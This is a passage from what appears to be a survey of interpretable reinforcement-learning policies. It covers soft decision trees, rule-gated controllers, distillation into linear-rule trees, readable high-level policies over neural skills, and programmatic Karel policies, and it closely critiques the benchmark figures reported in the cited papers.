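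The paper's abstract reports that ICCTs outperform other methods by up to 33 per cent in driving. This figure comes from the multi-lane ring, where the three networks returned 646, 1,240 and 1,012. The best ICCT beat their average of 966 by 33 per cent, but it beat the best of them, the middle-sized network with 3,266 parameters, by only 3 per cent. The other two networks' returns varied widely between training runs, so part of the advantage is that ICCTs trained more reliably on this task.

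The paper also reports that ICCTs have 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than deep networks, but the comparison is with the largest network. On lunar lander, a network with 222 parameters achieved a return of 289. An ICCT therefore differs from a network mostly in its form, since each decision goes through a few named tests and one short formula. This form also makes a tree fast to verify, and participants in a user study worked out its outputs more accurately than a network's. Paleja and colleagues prove that a large enough ICCT can approximate any continuous policy, but their proof uses leaves with fixed actions and gives no upper bound on the number of leaves needed.

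They then tested ICCTs on a simulation of the I-94 highway in Michigan, with 19 inputs and two actions, acceleration and steering. A tree with four leaves and two features per formula had the highest return, 911, and made no unsafe lane changes in ten episodes. A four-leaf tree with one feature per formula had a return only 6 per cent lower, but made 30 unsafe lane changes. The largest network made three and had one collision. Ten episodes are too few to establish that any of these policies is safe, but they show that policies with similar returns can differ widely in how many unsafe lane changes they make.

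### A neural network as the gate

An ordinary policy network is also a choice among linear rules. Most networks are built from ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, 3 × max(0, θ) − max(0, −θ) equals 3θ when θ is positive and θ when it is negative, so these two units encode two linear rules. In a larger network, each pattern of active and inactive units can have its own rule.

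Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, counted how many of these rules a network uses in practice. They tested policies on the running cheetah from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated robots. A network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units used about 950 different rules in an episode of 1,000 steps, even though running is repetitive. Much smaller networks, with a single hidden layer of four units, used between four and ten rules but got about half the return.

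Their alternative, the HyperCombinator, fixes the number of rules and leaves the gate as complex as it needs to be. It works in three steps:

1. A neural network reads the observation and gives each rule a score.
2. The policy selects the rule with the highest score.
3. That rule computes a weighted sum of the observation for each action, and a final function squeezes the results into the allowed range.

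Gradient descent trains the gate and the rules together, again with the straight-through estimator. The algorithm adds random noise to the scores only when it updates the policy, which helps the policy try different rules. When the agent acts, in training or afterwards, it always uses the rule with the highest score. The gate can collapse onto a single rule, which would leave a plain linear policy. To prevent this, Wabartha and Pineau add a small bonus for spreading the choices over all the rules.

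They list six properties that an interpretable policy of this kind should ideally have:

- The computation inside each rule is easy to understand.
- The choice of rule is easy to understand.
- The policy uses only one rule at a time, in training as well as afterwards.
- A reader can compare the chosen rule with the others.
- Each rule applies to a range of similar inputs.
- A reader can tell how each feature causally affects success at the task.

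By their own assessment, the HyperCombinator lacks the second and the last. A feature can have zero weight in the chosen rule and still be the reason that rule was chosen. For example, a cart-pole policy might have two rules, a force of 2θ and a force of −2θ, and a gate that picks between them by the cart's position. The position appears in neither formula, but it determines which way the cart goes. An ICCT would show a test on position at the top of the tree, while a HyperCombinator shows only that the policy used the second rule.

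Restricting the policy to a few rules reduces performance only slightly. Over 23 tasks from the suite with ten runs each, the interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of the runs), on a scale from 0 to 1, was .81 with up to eight rules, .85 with 64 and .87 for an unrestricted network. The confidence intervals for 64 rules and for the network overlap. With eight rules, the policy was at most 3 per cent worse than the network on 57 per cent of the tasks.

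These results come from training runs of one million steps. When Wabartha and Pineau trained for five million steps on four tasks, the HyperCombinator often learned faster at first, but the network eventually matched or overtook it. The early advantage is probably because each rule is trained in many states. On a walking task, adding rules improved performance up to 128 rules, but performance dropped at 256.

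Because the policy uses so few rules, their order can be informative. As the cheetah robot runs, the policy cycles through its rules in a regular pattern. In a maze, a four-legged robot with eight rules alternated between two of them to walk straight and between two others to turn. Its first steps used the turning rules, and a video showed that it had started out facing the wrong way. However, the policy chooses a rule afresh at every step, so it has no built-in skills that last many steps, and a reader has to discover these patterns.

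The gate is also far larger than the rules, which are the part a person can read. The cheetah has 17 inputs and six actions, so eight rules contain 8 × 17 × 6 = 816 weights, not counting the offsets that all the rules share. The gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and more than two million weights, which makes it about twice the size of the network that the HyperCombinator replaces. If the score of .81 depends on a gate this large, it is little evidence of what eight rules could achieve with a gate that a person can follow.

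### Gates made of examples or weighted sums

Earlier, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, had tried a different kind of gate, which compares the current state with a few remembered ones. Each "expert" consists of one example state s_i that the agent actually visited and one fixed action a_i. The policy measures the similarity of the current state s to each example and blends the actions:

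- similarity: k_i = c_i × exp(−τ‖s − s_i‖²)
- action: Σ k_i·a_i / (1 + Σ k_i)

Here ‖s − s_i‖ is the ordinary distance between the two states, τ sets how fast similarity falls with distance, and c_i is a learned weight. If two examples have similarities of 3 and 1 and actions of 1 and −1, the output is (3 − 1) / (1 + 4) = 0.4. The extra 1 in the denominator is the weight of a default action of zero. In a state unlike any of the examples, all the similarities are close to zero and so is the output, so a reader can see that the examples don't cover that state.

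This gives smooth control with fixed actions, because the blend changes gradually as the state moves. The similarity is also a non-linear feature with a clear meaning, as long as a person can recognise the situation in the example. To ensure this, Akrour and colleagues choose the examples only from recorded states. When they let gradient descent adjust the examples freely, the policy became much harder to interpret. Because blending lets several experts contribute to one action, the policy lacks the third property on Wabartha and Pineau's list. To limit the overlap, their algorithm favors sets of examples in which each visited state is close to one example and far from the next few.

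They tested the method on seven tasks, including four simulated robots. The ant, a robot with 28 inputs and eight actions, consistently learned to walk with only ten examples. The two-legged walker learned to keep its balance but never to walk, even with 40 examples. Policies with the most examples they tried on each task did better than networks trained with PPO on five of the seven tasks. They found policies with the fewest examples much easier to inspect, but these did worse than the networks on all seven. A reader of the ant's policy also has to judge similarity across 28 inputs at once, and the distance depends on each input's units.

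Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2024), in *SMoSE*, made the gate linear. Each of eight linear controllers has a score, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the controller with the highest score acts alone. Comparing any two controllers therefore takes one weighted sum. In their policy for a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target, for instance, the scores of controllers 1 and 3 are roughly

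S₁ = 2.7y − 5.6Δ and S₃ = 3.9y − 5.8Δ

where y is the vertical position of the target and Δ is how far the fingertip is above it. Subtracting them shows that controller 3 outscores controller 1 when 1.2y > 0.2Δ, which mostly depends on whether the target is in the upper half of the plane. But to act, a controller has to outscore all seven others, so a reader needs seven such comparisons to confirm one choice. Vincze and colleagues also distill the gate into eight small decision trees, one for each controller, but these are copies and can disagree with the gate.

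The controllers themselves need some care too. One torque of controller 6 is about

−6.2x + 5.4y + 5.2Δ

where x is the horizontal position of the target. The last two terms seem to pull in different directions, one towards the target's height and one away from it. Since Δ is the fingertip's height minus y, however, most of the y terms cancel, leaving roughly −6.2x + 5.2 × (fingertip height). Overlapping inputs can thus make a formula look more complicated than it is. Several other controllers push the arm away from the target. Vincze and colleagues suggest that one of them builds momentum for the controllers that act next, which is plausible, but nobody could confirm it from that controller's formula alone.

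They tested SMoSE on six simulated robots in the MuJoCo simulator. A network with about the same total number of parameters did better on five of the six:

| Robot | SMoSE | Network of equal size | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4,224 | 4,020 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,224 | 2,636 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 4,894 | 5,255 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,310 | 8,992 | 11,810 |
| Reaching arm | −5.5 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
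| Swimmer | 45 | 72 | 69 |

SMoSE uses only one controller at a time, so it may be fairer to compare it with a network that has as many parameters as SMoSE uses per decision. Such a network still did better on four of the six tasks. Even so, eight linear controllers seem to perform better than a large tree with fixed actions. Ringer and Tokic's tree had a return of 5,023 on the half-cheetah, although the two experiments differ in training and setup.

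Vincze and colleagues also report much higher returns than Akrour and colleagues' method, but this comparison is not reliable. They took the older figures from plots of results in a different simulator, PyBullet, whose robots are heavier and, according to Akrour and colleagues, generally harder to control. Vincze and colleagues' table also gives the same older figure, 2,210.5, for both the ant and the half-cheetah.

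### Copying a network into rules

The most recent of these methods returns to distillation. With continuous actions, a copy and the original almost never choose exactly the same action, so researchers usually measure fidelity by the average squared difference between their actions. Like the share of matching actions, this measure can mislead. Wabartha and Pineau distilled their cheetah policy into a network with 32 hidden units. The copy's error fell steadily during training, but its return stayed far below that of a HyperCombinator with eight rules. Training the copy on states it had reached itself did not help.

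Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, had more success with trees that use weighted sums in their tests and linear formulas at their leaves. Their method, ORCAID, has four stages:

1. It runs the network and groups the visited states into clusters. Then it draws new states around the cluster centres and records the network's action in each. This prevents the states that the network visits most often from dominating the data.
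2. It grows the tree one test at a time. For each candidate test, it fits the best linear formulas on both sides and measures the remaining error. It starts from random candidates and, if none is good enough, improves the best one with an evolutionary search. It also drops features from the formulas when they make little difference.
3. It merges neighboring leaves if a single formula fits both nearly as well, and simplifies the conditions that lead to them.
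4. It refines the rules with DAgger, adding only states where they differ clearly from the network.

On Mountain Car with continuous force, ORCAID reduced the network to two rules without any loss of return. ORCAID rescales position p and velocity v to lie between 0 and 1. One rule sets the force to 0.8p + 0.4 if any of three conditions holds, and the other sets it to 0.6p − 0.5v − 0.9 if none does. The first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so the first rule pushes right and the second pushes left. The policy has the same two options as the one-test tree that pushes in the direction of motion, except that the force varies. Merging made this visible, because the unmerged tree had more leaves, some with nearly the same formula.

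Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID on nine tasks with three other ways to copy a network, including ordinary decision trees. ORCAID's returns matched or beat the others' on nearly every task. The closest competitor, an older rule learner called Cubist, did slightly but not significantly better on the half-cheetah, and its rule sets were always larger than ORCAID's. Here too, a lower error did not always bring a higher return.

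The rules also helped improve the original network. Many robots are symmetrical, so the mirror image of a rule for one side should often work on the other. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues let randomly chosen mirrored rules override the network in parts of the state space. On the half-cheetah, 14 per cent of these attempts raised the return, by up to 2.9 per cent.

Six language models rated how well the rules explain the policy on a scale from 1 to 5, and a study with people was left for later. The average rating was 4.3 on Mountain Car but only 2.6 on the half-cheetah, where ordinary trees got 3.0. It is unclear how closely such ratings match human judgment, but the drop suggests that small formulas become harder to read as the number of joints grows.

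### How far these policies have scaled

The size of each controller, as well as the number of controllers, affects how much a reader has to take in. A full linear controller has one weight for every pair of an input and an action. The table lists the largest task each group tested and the number of weights in one controller, not counting offsets.

| Policy | Gate | Largest task (inputs, actions) | Controllers | Weights in one controller |
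|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Tamari and Kadour | Tests on one feature | Inverted pendulum (4, 1) | Up to 128 | None, fixed force |
| Paleja and colleagues, two features per formula | Tests on one feature | Multi-lane ring (66, 2) | 16 | 4 |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | Tests on weighted sums | Half-cheetah (17, 6) | Varies | Up to 102 |
| Akrour and colleagues | Similarity to examples | Ant (28, 8) | 10 to 40 | None, 8 fixed values |
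| Vincze and colleagues | Highest linear score | Ant (27, 8) | 8 | 216 |
| Wabartha and Pineau | Neural network | Humanoid (67, 21) | 8 or 64 | 1,407 |

A policy with many inputs can still have short formulas. The multi-lane ring has 66 inputs, almost as many as the humanoid, but a formula can use just two of them. More actions are harder to deal with, because each one needs its own formula and the formulas work together. Someone who wants to know why the humanoid stays upright has to consider 21 torques at once, and even eight HyperCombinator rules contain 11,256 weights. Formulas with two features each would reduce this to 336, but Paleja and colleagues tested such formulas only on tasks with one or two actions, so it is an open question whether a robot with many joints could walk with them.

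## A readable policy that chooses among neural skills

All the policies described so far choose an action, or a formula for one, at every time step. A person explaining what a robot did would use larger units, such as "it opened the microwave and then moved the kettle". A hierarchical policy can use similar units if its high-level policy leaves each chosen skill in control for several steps. The high-level policy only picks from a short list of skills, so it can be small enough to read even if every skill is a neural network.

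### The options framework

The usual definition of a skill comes from the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. An option has three parts:

- a start condition, which is the set of states in which the option can begin
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs
- a stopping condition β(s), which is the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches state s

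For an office robot, the option "deliver coffee" could start in any state where the robot is holding a cup. Its policy would steer the robot towards the office, and β would be 1 once the cup is on the desk and 0 otherwise. If β were instead 0.1 in every state, the option would last ten steps on average, and an episode of 300 steps would contain about 30 high-level choices.

Saulières lists three works in which a symbolic planner makes these choices. Such a planner uses logical rules about what each subtask requires and changes to find a sequence of subtasks. One of the three, *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), uses rules that experts wrote for a taxi game and for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The planner proposes a plan, and a neural network learns a skill for each subtask in it, with a reward for completing that subtask. Another component tracks how often each skill succeeds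 and estimates how much reward the subtask brings. The planner then looks for a plan with a higher estimated total reward, so subtasks that the networks fail to learn tend to drop out of the plan. The plans are readable because people chose the symbols, but the method also needs a pretrained function that recognizes those symbols in the game's images.

In a recent successor, *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the agent finds skills first and a language model then names them. Four yes-or-no facts describe the state of an office robot: has coffee, has mail, delivered coffee, delivered mail. If a skill changes the state from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0), the language model labels it "act(coffee, office)". The system stores the skill under that name only if its success rate is above a threshold. The label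 describes only which facts changed, so a skill that bumps into plants on the way would get the same name. A separate module enforces constraints such as avoiding plants.

### A tree over skills learned from data

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SkillTree*, used a decision tree as the high-level policy for robot arms. Their method, SkillTree, has three stages:

1. It cuts recorded robot trajectories into segments of equal length. An encoder network turns each segment into a vector, which the method replaces with the nearest entry in a codebook, a table of 8 or 16 learned vectors. A second network, the decoder, receives the current state and the codebook entry and has to reproduce the recorded actions. Each codebook entry then stands for one skill.
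2. A soft tree learns by reinforcement learning to pick a codebook entry, and the decoder acts on it for a fixed number of steps before the tree picks again. A penalty discourages choices that would be unusual in the recorded data.
3. The method runs the trained policy for 1,000 episodes and fits an ordinary tree of depth 6 to its choices.

For example, if the codebook contained only (0, 1) and (1, 0), a segment encoded as (0.9, 0.2) would be rounded to (1, 0), the second skill. The tree therefore has to choose one of at most 16 labels, whereas a policy without skills would have to output as many as nine continuous numbers. The last stage replaces hardening by largest weight, which Wen and colleagues avoid because it often damages performance.

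Wen and colleagues tested SkillTree on two kitchen tasks, a tabletop task called CALVIN and an office-cleaning task. Each kitchen task has four subtasks that the arm must complete in order, such as opening the microwave, moving the kettle, turning on a burner and switching on the light. They mainly compared SkillTree with SPiRL, which also learns skills from recorded data but has continuous skills and a neural high-level policy. VQ-SPiRL replaces the continuous skills with a codebook but keeps the neural high-level policy. The table gives the average number of subtasks completed. For the last row, they fitted the tree only to the more successful episodes.

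| Policy | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 | CALVIN | Office | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiRL | 3.08 | 2.82 | 2.77 | 1.48 | – |
| VQ-SPiRL | 2.97 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 1.69 | – |
| Ordinary tree copied from SPiRL | 2.11 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 949 to 998 |
| SkillTree, soft | 2.90 | 2.58 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 64 |
| SkillTree, distilled | 3.06 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.00 | 64 |
| SkillTree, distilled from good episodes | 3.25 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 64 |

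The fairest test of the tree itself is to compare the soft SkillTree with VQ-SPiRL, since both choose from a codebook. Neither is consistently better, and all the differences are within one standard deviation, so replacing the neural high-level policy with a tree seems to reduce performance little, if at all. The last row is less comparable because its policy was trained on selected good episodes, which lets a copy do better than its teacher, as it did on CALVIN. The neural methods did not get the same help.

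For the first kitchen task, a tree of depth 3 was enough to complete 3.03 subtasks on average. It has at most eight leaves, so it uses at most half of the 16 skills. Its tests compare arm and object positions to thresholds, and it does not use the 30 inputs, out of 60, that carry no information about the state.

However, each leaf of this tree contains only the number of a skill. To find out what the skills do, Wen and colleagues made the robot use a single skill for whole episodes and recorded which subtasks it completed. Each skill was better at some subtasks than others, so a reader can roughly label it. But the decoder also receives the whole state, so the same skill can do different things in different situations, which the tree doesn't show. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their low-level policy is still unexplained.

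### Rules over named skills

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, instead define the skills before training. Their system, NEXUS, gives each skill a name and its own reward function. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the skills are fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing for air. The inputs are the positions and other attributes of objects, which a real application would have to get from an object detector.

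Each skill is a neural network that learns Q-values for its own reward. All the skills learn from every step, including steps that another skill controlled. For instance, if the submarine picks up a diver by accident while fighting, the rescue skill learns from that.

Emunds and colleagues compare three kinds of high-level policy:

- The neural policy learns a Q-value for each skill from the game's own score and picks the skill with the highest value.
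- The symbolic policy follows fixed rules. In Seaquest, it surfaces if oxygen is low or the submarine is full of divers. Otherwise it fights if an enemy is close, rescues a diver if one is available, and fights if none of these conditions holds.
- The mixed policy uses rules only to narrow the choice, and learned Q-values decide among the skills that remain. Fighting is always an option, rescuing is an option when a diver is available, and surfacing is an option when oxygen is low or the submarine is full.

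GPT-4o, a language model, drafted much of this. Given the game's manual and a list of the observed quantities, it proposed skills, reward functions and selection rules. The researchers kept most of the structure but changed every reward function for the two main Atari games. For example, the draft for the fighting skill rewarded any drop in the number of enemies, even if an enemy had just swum off the screen. The final version rewards any increase in score and penalizes losing a life. The researchers also dropped a fourth skill, for avoiding obstacles, set the thresholds and reordered the priorities. For Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, they wrote the rewards themselves.

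NEXUS chooses a skill again at every step, so its skills need no stopping condition. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this. It proves that in a two-level hierarchy, an optimal high-level policy trained to let skills finish does at least as well if it can choose again at every step. In the paper's grid-world example, the agent took 12 steps on average when it let skills finish, 11 when the same policy could choose again at every step, and 8 when the high-level policy was trained to do so from the start. The guarantee can fail in deeper hierarchies, and letting skills finish can still help an agent explore during training.

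Reconsidering also makes the symbolic policy easier to check, because a reader can tell which skill is active from the current state alone. If the policy let skills finish, the reader would also need to know which skill started earlier.

### What the rule counts omit

Emunds and colleagues measured how much choosing skills rather than moves shortens the rules. On Seaquest, they compared NEXUS with NUDGE, a 2023 method whose logical rules choose each move directly. One NUDGE rule, for example, has the submarine fire left if it is facing left and a visible enemy is to its left at the same depth.

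| Policy | Rules | Conditions (predicates) | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.6 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The symbolic policy's four possible paths need 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks. Its average treats these paths as equally common, which is unlikely in a real game. The calculation also puts NUDGE at a disadvantage by counting every condition of a failed rule, even though a reader could stop at the first false one. If every failed rule failed at its first condition, NUDGE would need about 10.4 checks on average, still more than three times as many as NEXUS.

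More importantly, the rule counts leave out the skills, which are three neural networks. NUDGE's 16 rules choose the submarine's next move, but NEXUS's four rules choose one of these networks, which then chooses the move. Emunds and colleagues say that their claims concern why the policy selects a skill and what it trained the skill to achieve, not how the skill works. They leave a study with human readers for later.

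In the mixed policy, the counts omit part of the high-level decision too. The policy surfaced in only about 70 per cent of the steps where its rules allowed surfacing, and it went after divers in about 30 per cent of the steps where it could. The rules cannot explain these choices. When the researchers replaced the learned choice with a random one among the permitted skills, performance dropped in both games tested, so the Q-values were helping the policy choose better skills.

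### Game goals and simplified games

In many games, an agent can raise its score without pursuing the goal stated in the game's manual. A Seaquest agent can collect points by shooting enemies while rescuing few divers. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo should climb to her child, an agent can stay on the lower platforms and punch monkeys. Emunds and colleagues therefore measured progress towards the goals as well as scores. They also removed enemies and other threats after training, which makes the games easier for people but often makes trained agents perform worse.

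The table includes PQN, the ordinary Q-learning method that NEXUS builds on, and BlendRL, which combines logical rules with a neural policy. Kangaroo figures above 100 per cent presumably mean the agent continued into the next level.

| Policy | Seaquest score | Divers rescued | Divers, no enemies | Kangaroo level completed | Level completed, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 47% | 41% |
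| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 41.0 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 86% | 72% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 55.6 | 102% | 118% |

Every version of NEXUS made more progress towards the goals than PQN did. The symbolic policy benefited most from the removal of enemies in Seaquest, probably because its rules then sent the submarine after divers whenever one was available. But the policy's progress fell from 84 to 52 per cent in the simplified version of Kangaroo.

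BlendRL did better than NEXUS on all four measures of progress, although BlendRL's Seaquest results varied greatly between runs. NUDGE also did better than NEXUS in Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute both methods' better results to their large amount of hand-written logic. The case for NEXUS is therefore that its rules are shorter and take less work to write, not that it plays better.

NEXUS is also limited to discrete actions, because each skill acts by comparing the Q-values of every possible action. The researchers suggest replacing Q-learning with a method such as SAC but have not tested this. For now, SkillTree is the better evidence that readable high-level policies can control robot arms. Hierarchy also adds little if each skill does barely more than a single action. In the Atari game Freeway, for example, the skills "move up" and "avoid crash" correspond almost exactly to stepping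 forward and waiting.

### Skills that collapse or overlap

A readable choice among skills is useful only if the skills differ. They often don't when an agent learns them from the return alone, as in option-critic (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2017), which trains the skills, their stopping conditions and the high-level policy together.

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes two common failures, in which either every skill shrinks to a single step or one skill does everything. Bacon and colleagues explained that skills shrink because single actions are enough to solve any task, so an agent that maximizes return has no reason to keep longer skills. They added a fixed penalty for switching, so that a skill would stop only if another was better by more than the penalty. According to the overview, finding a general solution is still an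 open problem.

In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), the high-level policy chooses a skill and how long to run it. Suppose the best plan is to run one skill for eight steps. Choosing that skill twice for four steps each, or four times for two, produces the same actions and the same return, so maximizing return gives the policy no reason to prefer the longer duration. The method adds a bonus for varied choices, which encourages the policy to use all of these durations instead of only the shortest.

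Skills that last long enough can still be too similar to each other. Hyun, Choi and Kwak (2019), in *Disentangling Options with Hellinger Distance Regularizer*, found this problem in option-critic and added a training term that pushes the skills towards separate roles. The term makes the skills more distinct, but a person still has to work out what each role is.

The most detailed diagnosis comes from Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*. They tested option-critic in a four-room maze small enough to calculate the correct moves in every cell. With a penalty for every step, an agent with one skill took an average of 963 steps to reach the goal, out of a maximum of 1,000, while an agent with eight skills took 117. This looks like evidence that the eight-skill agent had divided the task into useful parts.

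Each skill was stuck on a wrong move in about 60 per cent of the cells, however many skills there were. But adding skills made it more likely that at least one would work in any given cell. The probability that all of them were stuck in the same cell fell from 59 per cent with one skill to 4 per cent with eight. When Liu and Jing forced every skill to stop after one step, the agent with eight skills still needed only 122 steps, so the benefit did not come from skills running for several steps.

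The cause was a lack of exploration inside the skills. The original settings multiply each update by 250, so the first action that looks slightly better than average becomes almost permanent. An advantage of 0.008 raises its probability from 25 to about 70 per cent. When Liu and Jing added random actions to 10 per cent of the training steps, a single skill reached the goal in 36.5 steps, while eight skills took 85. So in the original agent, each of the eight skills was a faulty attempt at the whole task, and they made up for one another's failures. A reader who saw that "skill 5" was active would have no idea what the agent was trying to do.

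### Modules that do not match their names

Naming the parts in advance does not solve the problem by itself. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues showed this outside reinforcement learning in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), which studied systems that answer questions by running small neural modules in a readable order. To check the sentence "all the dogs are black" against a picture, such a system finds the dogs, picks out the black ones, and compares the two counts.

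Training usually rewards only the final answer, so the order of the modules may not explain how the system reached it. The "find" module might mark only the black dogs instead of all the dogs, leaving nothing for "filter" to do. Subramanian and colleagues had people mark the correct output of each module in 536 examples, then compared the modules' actual outputs with these to get a faithfulness score (an F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms). One system's final answers were 71.2 per cent accurate, but its faithfulness was only 0.11 out of a possible 0.89.

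Three changes helped:

- **A weaker counting module.** The original module could see the image features and do the other modules' work itself. A small one without this access raised faithfulness to 0.28.
- **Direct training.** Training "find" and "filter" on their own subtasks first raised it further, to 0.36.
- **Less context.** For "red car", the representation of "car" can already include "red". Hiding the rest of the sentence from each module, together with the other two changes, raised faithfulness to 0.47 and left accuracy at 68.7 per cent.

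Even after all three changes, the modules were only about half as faithful as they could have been. The third change is especially relevant to skills because a neural skill normally receives the whole observation, so it can make decisions that the reader attributes to the high-level policy. In SkillTree, for example, one skill could complete two subtasks in a row without the tree choosing between them.

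Another approach is to let modules form during training and find out afterwards what they do. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) assigned each neuron in a policy network a position and penalized longer connections more heavily, so neurons that work together tend to cluster. An algorithm then detects the clusters based on the connections between neurons and which neurons are active at the same time.

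In small grid worlds, the clusters corresponded to directions of movement. To test this, the researchers disabled one cluster at a time by setting all its weights to −50. In one network, disabling the up-down cluster reduced the frequency of up and down moves by 95 per cent. The separation was weaker in a network with a smaller penalty, where disabling the left-right cluster reduced left and right moves by only 42 per cent. At the penalty strength where modules appeared, average return fell by 0.8 per cent in one task and by 11 to 13 per cent in two others.

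An experiment can confirm what these modules do, but their functions are not necessarily the ones a person would have chosen. The networks had to reach a goal and avoid obstacles, yet they did not develop one module for each. The largest of these worlds had only 18 cells, so it is unclear whether equally clean modules would form in a policy for a harder task.

### Whether explicit rewards fix the meaning

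A defender of NEXUS could reply that its skills differ from option-critic's because each has its own reward. A skill rewarded only for collecting divers is unlikely to become a second fighting skill. Anyone who can follow a few lines of code can also see from the reward what each skill was trained to do. Subramanian and colleagues' results partly support this reply, since direct training made their modules more faithful.

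Emunds and colleagues found that NEXUS agents learned most of the intended behaviors, while ordinary agents concentrated on whichever raised the score. They also trained a single network on the skill rewards, and in one version they switched between the rewards using the same rules as NEXUS. The single network learned some of the behaviors but failed to coordinate them, so using a separate network for each skill seems to matter too.

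But a skill's name can be a poor description of what the skill is rewarded for. The "fight enemies" skill is rewarded for any increase in score, and in Seaquest the player also scores by bringing divers to the surface. The skill is also penalized for losing a life, and the policy uses it by default when there is no enemy nearby and no diver to rescue. "Stay alive and score points" would be a more accurate name. A reader can discover this from the reward function, but not from the four selection rules.

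Even a well-chosen reward shows only what training encouraged, and the network may have found a shortcut. Soligo and colleagues trained a policy for Pong and found that it relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent always follows the ball, so its paddle is a good clue to the ball's position. A skill named "return the ball" and rewarded for doing so could learn the same shortcut and fail against an opponent who moves differently.

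The evidence that NEXUS's skills match their names is also indirect. The researchers plot each skill's reward for NEXUS and for agents that have no skills, so these figures must describe the whole agent's behavior. They show that the agent rescues divers, but not that the rescue skill is responsible. Running one skill at a time, as Wen and colleagues did, or disabling one, as Soligo and colleagues did with their modules, would help settle this. A stricter test would start each skill in states where the rules select it and check whether it earns more of its own reward than the other skills do from the same states. If the skills were short programs instead of networks, a reader could also check them line by line.

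## Policies written as programs built from smaller programs

In a readable hierarchy, a program can replace a neural skill, such as "rescue a diver", so that a reader can check each step. It can also replace the high-level policy that chooses the next skill. Researchers have made much more progress on replacing skills than on replacing the high-level policy.

A policy written as a program is called a programmatic policy. Such policies are still rare. Saulières counts three works that train them directly and five that use them as readable copies.

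### Karel's language

Most experiments on combining programs use Karel, a simulated robot from a 1981 programming textbook. Karel moves around a grid with walls and can pick up or put down markers. It has five actions (move, turnLeft, turnRight, putMarker and pickMarker) and can test whether the squares in front, to the left and to the right are clear and whether there is a marker on its own square. The words IF, ELSE, WHILE and REPEAT control the order of the actions. For example, this program puts a marker in each corner of an empty room:

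```
REPEAT 4 times
    WHILE frontIsClear
        move
    putMarker
    turnLeft
```

Karel has to start with a wall directly to its right. It walks to the corner, leaves a marker, turns left and does the same along the next wall.

Unlike a decision tree, a program can act differently in two situations that look the same, because it keeps track of which line it has reached. In a loop of "move, move, turnLeft", Karel may see clear squares all around it three times in a row but turns only the third time. A tree that used Karel's four tests could distinguish only 2⁴ = 16 situations and would have to act the same way each time one recurred. The drawback is that a reader needs to know both Karel's surroundings and the current line of the program to predict its next action.

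### Five programs in a row

Changing one word of a program can change its behavior completely, so gradient descent cannot adjust programs directly. LEAPS, a 2021 method, uses two neural networks, one that turns a program into a vector and one that turns a vector back into a program. Training gives programs that behave alike similar vectors. LEAPS then tries many vectors, runs the resulting programs, averages the vectors of the best ones and searches again around that average. It has difficulty finding programs much longer than its training examples, which had at most 40 tokens (words and brackets), compared with 17 for the four-corner program.

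Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs*, built longer behaviors out of these short programs. Their method, HPRL, works as follows:

1. A neural network looks at the whole grid and outputs a vector of 64 numbers.
2. The decoder turns the vector into a program of up to 40 tokens.
3. Karel runs the program until it ends or has taken 100 actions.
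4. The network looks at the new grid and chooses the next program, until it has chosen five.

The network gets a reward after each program, so it can learn which of the five programs helped. LEAPS gets only one total reward for the whole episode.

The table gives average returns over five training runs, with 1 meaning the task was completely solved. It leaves out two easy tasks that all three methods solved. The network in the first column chooses every action itself. Its figures for the last four tasks come from a later comparison in *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2024).

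| Task | Network | LEAPS | HPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in each corner | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Add markers to the marked squares in a row | 0.32 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Collect rubbish in an apartment | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Harvest a full field | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Fetch a key and deliver it | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Visit every square once | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Put one marker on every square | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
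| Play Snake | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

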